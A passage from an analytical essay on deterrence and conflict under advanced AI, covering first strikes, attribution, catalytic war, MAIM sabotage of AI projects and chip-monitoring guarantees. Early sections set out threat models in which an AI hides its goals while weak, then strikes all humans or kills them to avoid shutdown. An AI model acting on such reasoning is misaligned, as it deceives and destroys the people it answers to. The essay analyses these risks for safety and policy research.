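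Leaders have other reasons to care about civilians. They have families and friends, and some have to win elections. But voters' power may weaken if a government no longer needs their labor, taxes or military service. Mohseni makes the related point that if AI remains a tool, how well people fare depends on how much those who control it care about everyone else.

An enemy can adapt by threatening what such leaders still value, as American planners did with the Soviet leadership in the 1970s. A similar plan today could target automated factories, computers and the leaders' own shelters. But deep underground shelters are hard to destroy, and leaders who expected these threats would try to spread out their factories. Retaliation may still deter such leaders, but it would require more accurate weapons and better intelligence than threatening cities does.

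### Striking everyone at once

An attacker that destroys every other group at the same time does not have to worry about bystanders retaliating. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI that eliminated all humans would guarantee that they could never threaten it again. While the AI was still weaker than humans, it would have reason to hide its goals and pretend to share theirs.

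An AI that nobody knows is hostile can still read a public warning that any attack will bring retaliation. But people can't see what the AI is preparing, so its estimate of *q* may be far below theirs.

In a draft paper on whether one or many superintelligent AIs will shape the future, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the timing of such an attack. The first AI starts preparing an attack before its rival starts preparing a defense. The attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the rival's delay plus the time the rival needs to build a defense. For example, suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare, and the rival starts 15 days late and needs 20 days to build a defense. The defense would be ready on day 35, five days after the attack.

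A retaliatory force might be ready sooner. If the rival could build a survivable one in 10 days, it would have it on day 25, though it would still have to convince the attacker that the force existed. If the attacker keeps its preparations secret, the rival may start far too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first AI attacks as soon as it can and that bargaining fails, so their model is about whether an attack would succeed rather than whether it would be worthwhile.

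The infrastructure reply is strongest against an attack that kills everyone, because the AI would have to run everything by itself from the next day. Cotra thinks AIs would need to be self-sufficient to drive humans extinct. But companies would have good commercial reasons to build the necessary robots and factories openly, so an AI would not have to build them in secret.

### Would it rather wait or bargain?

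War destroys resources that the two sides could have divided, so even bitter enemies usually have some deal that both prefer to fighting. In Goldstein's version of the standard bargaining model, the winner takes everything that survives. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, fighting gives each an average of 40%. Both do better under any division that gives each more than that.

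An AI that doesn't mind the destruction can still prefer a deal to war. If it counts only its share, it expects 50% from war, so any division that gives it between 50% and 60% is better for both sides. But its indifference lets it demand more than it could if it minded the destruction.

Trade could make peace more attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AI systems basic legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, would enable cooperation that creates immense value in the long run. They acknowledge that these rights would not prevent every catastrophic conflict. According to Mohseni, they also exclude the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans.

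A patient AI that is becoming more powerful also has a reason to wait, because attacking later will be safer and it may eventually get what it wants without fighting. But humans may not trust the AI to keep a deal once it is stronger. This gives them a motive for preventive war, which in turn gives the AI a reason to strike first.

Goldstein therefore thinks war between humans and AIs is a serious risk even if both sides are rational. Possible remedies include limiting how fast AI improves and measuring its abilities better, since the two sides can reach a deal more easily if they agree on who would win a war. Goldstein's analysis covers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, but a vastly stronger AI might not bargain with people at all.

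### Does the danger require unbounded aims?

The argument about losing 99% depends most on the AI having unbounded, long-term aims, so that more of the distant future is always worth a great deal to it, however much it already has. Suppose instead that having all the unclaimed resources rather than half would be worth at most 20 extra units to A. It would then make no sense for A to lose 49.5 of its 50 units to get them, and in the original two-group model a 31% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter A.

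Mohseni draws a similar division between AIs with limited and unlimited goals. Once an AI neither needs people nor has reason to fear them, trade and threats can no longer secure people a good deal from either kind. But an AI with limited goals may have little use for what people own and may leave them alone. Mohseni's stronger conclusion, that an AI would have to share human values almost perfectly for people to stay better off than before AI, holds only if the AI keeps wanting more resources as its abilities grow.

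The other cases rest on much weaker assumptions. A group can demand half the world out of ordinary greed, and leaders can neglect their civilians without caring about distant stars. The AI in the shutdown table is not especially far-sighted either, since a discount factor of 0.99 gives less than 5% weight to anything 300 steps away. Even an AI with modest aims might kill everyone if it no longer needed people and thought they were likely to shut it down.

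An AI that cares more about the long term than people do would be willing to accept more damage now for a larger share of the future. Christiano acknowledged that such an AI might gain a one-time advantage in influencing the long term, but did not think this would change the basic logic of strategy-stealing. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Mohseni includes ways of giving AI satiable goals among the tools people need to build while they still have leverage.

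## Does deterrence work with many groups, small groups and unidentified attackers?

Strategists developed mutual assured destruction for the United States and the Soviet Union, two large states that could each tell where an attack had come from. But in a future with many AI-equipped groups, hundreds might be able to attack, some might be too small to maintain a retaliatory force, and a victim might not know whom to punish.

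### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose deterrence works well on everyone, but each actor still has a 0.1% chance of attacking in any given year because of recklessness, error or a loss of control. The chance of at least one attack in a year is about 1% with ten actors and about 63% with a thousand. To keep the yearly risk at 1% with a thousand actors, each actor's chance of attacking would have to fall to about 0.001%.

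These figures assume that knowing what one actor does doesn't help predict what the others will do. AI could easily make this assumption false. If all thousand actors relied on the same AI system, a fault in it might make them all attack in the same year, once in a thousand years on average. The yearly chance of any attack would then be only 0.1%, but a thousand attacks would come at once. One attack could also set off others by convincing nervous groups that they are next.

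The calculation also treats every actor as equally dangerous. If 999 actors each had a 0.001% yearly chance of attacking and one had a 10% chance, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be about 11%, nearly all of it from that one actor. In a world with many actors, the total risk therefore can't fall below the risk from those who are hardest to deter.

More actors can also mean more punishment, since the witnesses Korhonen describes may act against the attacker too. If the victim has a 50% chance of retaliating and each of ten others has a 5% chance of punishing the attacker, the attacker escapes punishment 30% of the time. If the rest of the two-group model is unchanged, the threat can then outweigh a prize of up to about 257 units, compared with 110 before.

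An attacker may not know how many third parties there are. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies an agent that has found another nearby and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or hold back, while others it hasn't noticed may be close enough to react. In one example, the neighbor is certain to keep attacking. Over three time steps, the agent survives for an average of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it holds back, as long as nobody else interferes. But an unseen agent might attack whoever strikes and help whoever holds back, which could make holding back better than striking by up to 0.9 steps. Striking is certain to be better only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is at most 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 45%. When the agent looks two hundred steps ahead, the limit is about 4%.

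Dam proves only that, above the limit, some beliefs about the unseen agents would make another choice better than striking. Striking could still be right, and the same uncertainty weakens the case for collaborating or doing nothing. Hidden observers may make a cautious attacker hesitate, but a group could hardly rely on them for protection.

### Tracing an attack

A group can't retaliate without knowing who attacked it. This was a minor problem for the Cold War rivals because, as Edwards (2017) notes, the source of a massive nuclear strike is easy to identify.

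A pathogen can spread widely before doctors notice it. Investigators must then determine whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack before they can ask who was responsible. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) lists three outbreaks whose origins investigators struggled to determine: the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007, and COVID-19. The anthrax investigation took nearly a decade and cost $100 million, but according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

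Investigators can also use informers, intercepted messages and the circumstances of the outbreak. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* notes that if an incident happens during a conflict, suspicion falls on the belligerents. That suspicion is reasonable, but it also makes a conflict a good time for an outsider to attack.

Hackers can work through other people's computers and copy other groups' tools. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three kinds of mistake a victim can make, and each has happened:

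- **Missing an attack.** While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders.
- **Blaming the wrong attacker.** In 1998 the Pentagon initially attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
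- **Seeing an attack that never happened.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate one.

### What doubt does to the threat

When there are several suspects, the retaliation probability *q* in the two-group model also depends on whether the victim identifies the attacker correctly. If *q* would otherwise be 90% and the victim is right 82% of the time, *q* falls to about 74%, and the largest prize that the threat can outweigh drops from 990 units to about 310.

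The fall will be larger if the victim refuses to retaliate until it is fairly sure who attacked. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender wants to punish only the attacker. If the defender gains 0.3 from punishing the right group and loses 0.7 from punishing the wrong one, it retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure. The more suspects there are, the stronger the evidence must be. With two equally likely suspects, the evidence must be about 2.3 times as probable if the accused is guilty as if the other suspect is. With ten suspects the figure is 21, and with a thousand it is about 2,300.

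Attackers can also hide behind one another. If A and B attack equally often and the evidence doesn't distinguish them, each is 50% likely to be responsible for a given attack. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, the chance that B is responsible falls to 25%. B then has less retaliation to fear, and so more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government can't deter its rivals one at a time, because ignoring a minor attacker gives the major ones someone to hide behind. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it was already notorious for hacking.

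Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates only if it is at least 70% sure who attacked. After every attack it is 80% sure that A was responsible, so it always retaliates. A new test then proves A's guilt in half of the cases where A is guilty and shows nothing otherwise. When the test shows nothing, the defender's confidence drops to 67%, so it doesn't retaliate. If A attacks, it now escapes retaliation half the time. The defender could avoid this by committing in advance to retaliate at 67%, but Baliga and colleagues warn against promising harsher retaliation after every kind of evidence. A group that expects punishment even when it is innocent has less reason to hold back.

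### Does AI make tracing easier?

AI can already find patterns that reveal who designed a piece of DNA. In a 2021 contest, the best system picked the right laboratory from more than 1,300 in 81.9% of cases. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* reports that the top teams beat earlier models by 10 percentage points. In July 2026 the American defense research agency DARPA announced the winners of another contest, in which teams had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of data for signs that somebody had released or altered a pathogen. An official says in DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) that the best methods improved on current tools by orders of magnitude.

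A real attacker would be harder to identify than the laboratories in the 2021 contest, which had openly submitted their plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, to a repository. Secret laboratories don't submit any. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article adds that samples may be degraded, that some methods of altering an organism leave no detectable signature, and that a sophisticated attacker could plant a false one. It suggests training systems to recognize the country instead of the laboratory, which a 2020 study did for 33 countries with over 75% accuracy. Other governments would still have to believe the result, and most of these systems give no explanation for it.

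*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that AI could make cyberattackers either easier or harder to identify. AI can analyze far more evidence than human investigators can, but many attackers may use similar AI tools, or use AI to imitate one another. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) had AI agents play five known hacking groups in simulated attacks. It warns that when different attackers use the same agents, the early stages of their attacks look alike, and that impersonating a known group takes little more than changing settings.

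*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a way to identify which AI model an attacking agent runs on. Defenders set traps that lead the agent to write text, then compare the text's style with samples from known models. On two traps, the method picked the right model out of 15 between 90% and 92% of the time. But thousands of people may use the same model, so knowing the model does little to identify the person who sent the agent.

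Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. But the label "Russian-speaking" doesn't establish whether a government was involved. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

AI will probably make careless attackers easier to trace, but it is less likely to expose capable groups that prepare for years and test their methods against the same forensic tools investigators use, and these groups are the most important to deter.

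### Wars provoked by a third party

An attacker that can disguise itself could also make two rivals fight each other. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war. They feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and, like a chemical catalyst, emerge unchanged. No such war happened, but Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that one is becoming more plausible.

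In one of its scenarios, a third party attacks the computers of two nuclear states and makes each believe the other did it. In another, a state hires hackers to plant a fake video in one rival's intelligence system, showing another rival's commanders planning a first strike. In a cruder real case in 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

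A small group has the strongest motive to trick others into retaliating against each other. Suppose A and B hold 50 units each and C holds one, about 1% of the total. If C tricks A and B into ruining each other, they fall to 5 units each and C's share rises to 9%. If C wants only to maximize its share, it gains on average when the trick has more than an 11% chance of working, even if it would lose everything by failing. Making A's and B's threats more certain doesn't discourage C, because C is counting on them to retaliate.

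Real rivals are better protected than A and B because they can telephone each other, and a state whose forces can survive an attack has time to investigate. The danger is greatest when a state is prepared to launch on warning and already expects an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace, and warns that this could tempt attackers and increase the risk of escalation between great powers.

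A state could also arm other groups to provoke its rival. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast interview, Kevin Frazier asked whether China might let dangerous AI reach groups that would draw the United States into a Middle Eastern war. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, thought this would be imprudent because dangerous AI abilities tend to come together, so a state could hardly supply one without also supplying others that might threaten it.

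### The minimum size of a deterrent

Much of what a retaliatory force needs, such as a protected command system and a way to find out who attacked, costs the same whether the group is large or small. Korhonen cites a study which assumed that being able to hit ten American cities with one nuclear weapon each would deter the United States. But if an attacker could destroy 95% of a group's weapons first, the group would need 200 to be left with ten. AI may make the weapons themselves much cheaper without making them easy to hide from a richer enemy.

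This is a problem for Christiano's 99 human groups. If the smallest survivable force required 0.5% of the world's resources, each group would have to use half of what it owned to build its own. If all 99 shared one force, each would use only about 0.5% of its own resources. The groups have a strong reason to pool their defenses, but each would then depend on the others to retaliate on its behalf.

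A smaller group may be able to threaten a stronger one with heavy losses. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, which opens a set of articles on new military technology, point out that Ukraine has inflicted over a million casualties on nuclear-armed Russia and effectively neutralized its Black Sea fleet, partly with cheap drones. They think this might make other potential aggressors hesitate. But Ukraine is a large country with generous allies, and the prospect of heavy losses did not prevent the invasion.

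### Relying on an ally

Groups that can't afford a retaliatory force need someone else to retaliate for them. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. France went on to build its own nuclear force.

A simple example illustrates his doubt. Suppose A and P hold 50 units each, and P has promised to protect C, which holds 5. A destroys 90% of C's units. If P retaliates and A strikes back, A and P each fall to 5 units, so P would lose 45 units to avenge a loss of 4.5. Protecting its share of influence gives P no reason to fight either, because C's loss raises that share from 47.6% to 49.8%, and the war would return it to 47.6%.

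A protector may still have reasons to retaliate for an ally, such as its reputation, its other allies or its troops on the ally's territory. But its promise to do so is even weaker when it's unclear who attacked, because a government that doesn't want to retaliate can always ask for more proof.

But even a doubtful promise may deter an attack on a small group, because a small group is a less valuable target. With unclaimed resources worth 1,000 units, A would gain only about 21 units by destroying C and lose 45 units in a war with P. By Aambø's rule, A holds back if it thinks there is at least a 32% chance that P will keep its promise. Deterring an attack on an equal rival for the same resources requires a 90% chance of retaliation. P's promise has to be more believable if A can seize what C owns or wants C's territory for some other reason.

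### Groups without a country

Hendrycks believes that powerful states can deter one another but that nobody can robustly deter non-state actors. In 1995, for example, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A threat of massive retaliation would have been useless because the cult's members lived among the people the government was trying to protect. Japan could threaten them only with the police and the courts, which did not stop them.

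Some non-state groups are easier to deter than Aum. In the interview, Hendrycks uses "rogue actors" for terrorists and others who are imprudent or don't care about surviving, so almost by definition threats won't work on them. But a company with an advanced AI has buildings, bank accounts and executives who don't want to go to prison. Many armed groups hold territory or depend on a government that outsiders can threaten. Even if deterrence works on most of these groups, a single exception may be enough to make the world unsafe.

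For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping AI chips and the most dangerous AI systems away from rogue actors, as governments already try to do with nuclear material. It expects the United States and China to cooperate because such groups threaten both. These restrictions may delay them, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a system with a given ability, so more and more groups will be able to build one with the chips they can get.

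### Fewer holders or less profitable attacks?

Some people who worry about cheap weapons of mass destruction argue that mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of actors grows, so one or two governments should take control of the most advanced AI before others can use it to make such weapons. The same people expect that a small faction within the ruling group could protect itself and the public if it had these weapons, because stronger rivals would be deterred from attacking it, as the United States is deterred from attacking North Korea.

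These two claims are compatible. A weapon can protect its owner while endangering everyone else, and that danger may be tolerable with ten owners but not with a thousand. But the second claim holds only if the faction has a force that its rivals can't seize or disable. North Korea has its own territory and army, whereas a few officials in a shared government would have neither, and their colleagues might arrest them before they could use a weapon. Everyone outside the ruling group would also lose the protection of their own shares and have to rely on the group's goodwill. Even with only ten owners, if each had a 0.1% chance of attacking per year, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years would be 39%.

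Others hope to make attacks unprofitable without giving anyone so much power. Security specialists sometimes speak of an "attacker's dilemma", in which the attacker has to avoid mistakes at every stage because the defender needs to notice only one. If an attack takes 20 steps and each carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, the defender has a 64% chance of finding out before the end. Larger plots are usually easier to discover because they involve more people, any of whom might talk.

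This approach suits a world of many groups because it can lower the chance of attack for all of them without each needing a doomsday weapon. Its main weakness is that discovery has to come before the attack, since identifying whoever released a plague wouldn't save its victims. Attackers with AI may also need far fewer human accomplices. If AI cut the number of risky steps from 20 to five, the chance of discovery would fall from 64% to 23%.

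## Can threats against AI projects protect those about to lose their deterrent?

A threat to retaliate is no use to a state whose rival can destroy its forces first. If a state expects a rival's lead in AI to cancel its second-strike capability within a few years, it may do better to threaten the AI project now, while it can still retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a system based on this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

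### What would trigger sabotage?

These projects aim to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at almost every cognitive task. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that other states would have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeded or failed, because a rival could use a superintelligence to develop weapons that nobody else could match, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect capable states to act before the project is finished.

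In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest "intelligence recursion" as a specific trigger. This is when AI systems do AI research and design their successors without human researchers. They think it is the most plausible way for a state only months ahead to gain a lead that nobody can close.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference in an AI model's training, then progress to cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centers or their power supply. Starting with milder measures would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy targets because they need hardware worth billions of dollars in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

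Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the default regime because it needs no treaty. States already spy on each other's technology and prepare cyberattacks, and a state that feared for its survival would use whatever means it had. Their proposals, such as clearer warnings and eventually inspections, are meant to make this situation less dangerous.

The two-group model shows why B might carry out such a threat. In the earlier example with unclaimed resources worth 100, A's lead in AI had cut B's chance of retaliating to 10%. Peace was worth 100 to B, and being struck first was worth 18. A war that ruined both sides would be worth 55. Suppose A does not have that lead yet, and B can sabotage A's project at a 30% risk of starting the ruinous war. If sabotage otherwise always works, B does better to sabotage the project once it sees more than about a 17% chance that A would use its lead to attack.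 If sabotage otherwise works only half the time, the threshold is about 25%.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Sabotage need not destroy either country, so the threat is easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities. If the threat fails to deter A, carrying it out can still protect B, whereas retaliating after a devastating attack would not restore what B had lost.

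Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has less reason to start it. This is right about deterring the project, but the victim might still retaliate against the wrong state, and a third party could sabotage a project to provoke a war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues expect this to create a hair-trigger balance in which each side watches the other's AI projects with near paranoia.

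Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent because it is mild. Suppose A would gain 100 units by finishing its project and lose 5 if B wrecked it. By Aambø's rule, the threat deters A only if sabotage is at least 95% likely to succeed. If the response would instead make A lose 45 units, as nuclear retaliation does in the two-group model, a 69% chance of success would be enough.

### Can rivals see the red line?

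*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state will respond. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. The other four are that the threatening state must be able to respond, it must be willing to respond, the threatened loss must exceed the rival's gain, and the rival must take both into account.

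According to the essay, MAIM's biggest problem is its red line. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when it becomes fully automatic. A government could advance in small steps without ever giving its rival a good reason to attack. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this through espionage.

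Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. According to the essay, this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten something else its rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test that threshold. Early, mild sabotage can also show a rival which activities are unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

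Ambiguity is less of a problem when everyone can see what has happened. A government will know that its power grid has failed, but it may not know what a rival's data center is computing. Suppose a rival runs 20 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous, and spies correctly flag a dangerous project 90% of the time but wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. A state that sabotaged every flagged project would hit about 2.8 projects on average, and about two-thirds of them would be harmless.

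MIRI's essay therefore recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other states could detect either activity more easily, but enforcing such limits would delay many of the benefits of AI.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

A developer whose training run goes wrong can usually restore a copy saved before the damage. MIRI's essay notes that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Damaging AI chips in different buildings, made and run by different companies, might be harder, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but didn't stop them.

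Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is somewhat more optimistic about sabotage because computing power is now very concentrated. China might also hide malicious code in American AI systems, or merely claim that it had, to make the United States stop trusting them for military use. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but this would itself be a nuclear attack, which MAIM is supposed to help states avoid.

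Repeated attempts make long-term prevention difficult. If a state tries once a year and each attempt has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 65%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only needs to work for some years, until states can verify what others are doing. A short delay could also protect B's share. If B is six months behind and sabotage delays A by six months, A's lead disappears, unless A sabotages B in return.

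### Is the prize too large?

Some critics compare superintelligence to a jackpot because it might bring its owner extraordinary wealth and power, whereas nuclear war brings only loss. If the possible gain is unlimited, no limited punishment can outweigh it. In the example above, raising A's gain from 100 to 10,000 raises the success rate that sabotage needs from 95% to 99.95%.

An unlimited prize would defeat nuclear deterrence too, so this weakness is not unique to MAIM. Governments also probably don't value AI dominance this highly. Delaney argues that dominance is not a key priority for the American public, which would care more about avoiding a nuclear war if one seemed likely. However large the prize, the winner might also share it. If the losers would benefit greatly too, B has less reason to sabotage A, and neither has much reason to rush.

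The problem is most severe when the winner takes everything and waiting brings no safety, as in Tan's model of an AGI race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the earlier example, this range runs from 20 to 1,020.

Fear of a worse disaster does not shrink this region. If ruin meant a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile would rise to 10,020, but players would still deploy for any prize above 20. A player deploys even more readily if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 49%, the prize above which it deploys falls from 20 to zero. For similar reasons, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race by itself.

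Tan's players can only deploy or wait, and MAIM would give them a third option, sabotage. If the prize is 500, deploying is worth −260 to a player, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −500. Suppose that attempting sabotage doesn't reduce the player's payoff, and that neither player deploys if it works. Sabotage is then better than deploying if its chance of success is above 48%. It could therefore provide the safety that waiting lacks, though a risk of war would raise the threshold.

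*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies a similar choice in a model of the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in a single round the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. The possibility of sudden weapons breakthroughs or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. But Root also finds that accumulating dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of AI.

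### Would states carry out the threat?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the case for MAIM into three claims, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
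| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain the United States, which is low for something described as the default. The estimates are personal judgments, and if each were 80%, the chance would be 51%.

Each claim is open to serious doubt. Many influential people in China are skeptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders who do take the possibility seriously may prefer to copy or steal American AI rather than risk a war. The United States may also think China is bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" and then done little. The claims also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges, because China has less reason to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

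Hendrycks and Khoja's broader defense is that most of the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, states would have poor information about their rivals and reasons to attack them early. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that every measure they recommend would reduce it. For example, they advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, but lighter protection also makes a project easier to attack by mistake.

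### Reassurance and resilience

Other strategies try to make attacking AI projects less tempting. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Karl Mueller considers protecting AI projects, threatening to punish attacks on them, and reassuring rivals, for example by sharing technology. He stresses that leaders act on what they believe. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state, but a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might still attack.

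Under Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to disrupt. It would disperse and protect its data centers and other infrastructure, and keep the ability to retaliate in many ways.

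This strategy relies on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. If it does, a state that falls slightly behind in one field will have time to adapt. If automated research instead produces a large lead within months, a promise not to attack could leave the weaker state with no way to stop its rival. Mazarr acknowledges that promises will not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

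In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. They call for a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

Both strategies conflict with MAIM over how well states should protect their data centers. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should want data centers in remote places, without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could sabotage them with less risk of deaths or escalation. Resilience requires data centers that are hard to sabotage. If A protects its data centers well, A has less reason to fear an attack, but B may lose its last means of stopping A. B would feel safer only if it could also protect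 its own retaliatory force, which may be too expensive for a state that is falling behind.

### Can a leader prove that it won't use its advantage?

*Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war particularly plausible when states can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Delaney explains that such promises are hard to believe because a government with overwhelming power no longer has to worry about the international pressure that normally makes it keep its word. A government could build the promise into its AI by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this rule, but few governments would want to restrict themselves so completely.

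Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose monitoring each AI chip with a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed certain rules, or stop the chip from breaking them. To prevent cheating, rivals could design the device together, or each could build the enclosures for the other's chips.

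International inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and an over 99% chance if 5,000 were compromised. The system would still need people to watch factories, track chips and search for secret data centers.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such hardware might support. A sovereignty guarantee would let a state get ahead in AI as long as it didn't threaten other states' independence, in particular by developing ways to defeat their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting far ahead. To maintain the balance, states could limit computing power, share their best models, or give each other the power to switch off much of their AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe this last option as a less explosive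 version of MAIM.

The sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leader but is much harder to verify. Inspectors could look for known threats, such as advanced missile defenses, but they would have to monitor the leader's entire research system to rule out methods nobody had thought of yet. Aarne and Petrie think such monitoring might become possible if AI running on the monitored chips did most of the research, but it would be extremely intrusive.

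The promises also preserve different things. Suppose that in the two-group model the unclaimed resources are worth 1,000, and that A will end up with 80% of them without a war because of its lead in AI. The possible results are:

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty guarantee | 850 | 250 |
| Balance-of-power guarantee | 550 | 550 |
| War now that ruins both | 505 | 505 |

The sovereignty guarantee protects B's existing 50 units but lets its share of the unclaimed resources fall to 20%. B would therefore prefer a war that ruined both sides, even if it believed A's promise completely. This holds only when the unclaimed resources are worth more than 150 units to B. A government that cares mainly about its present territory and people would be much happier with the guarantee.

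### Why would the leader sign a treaty?

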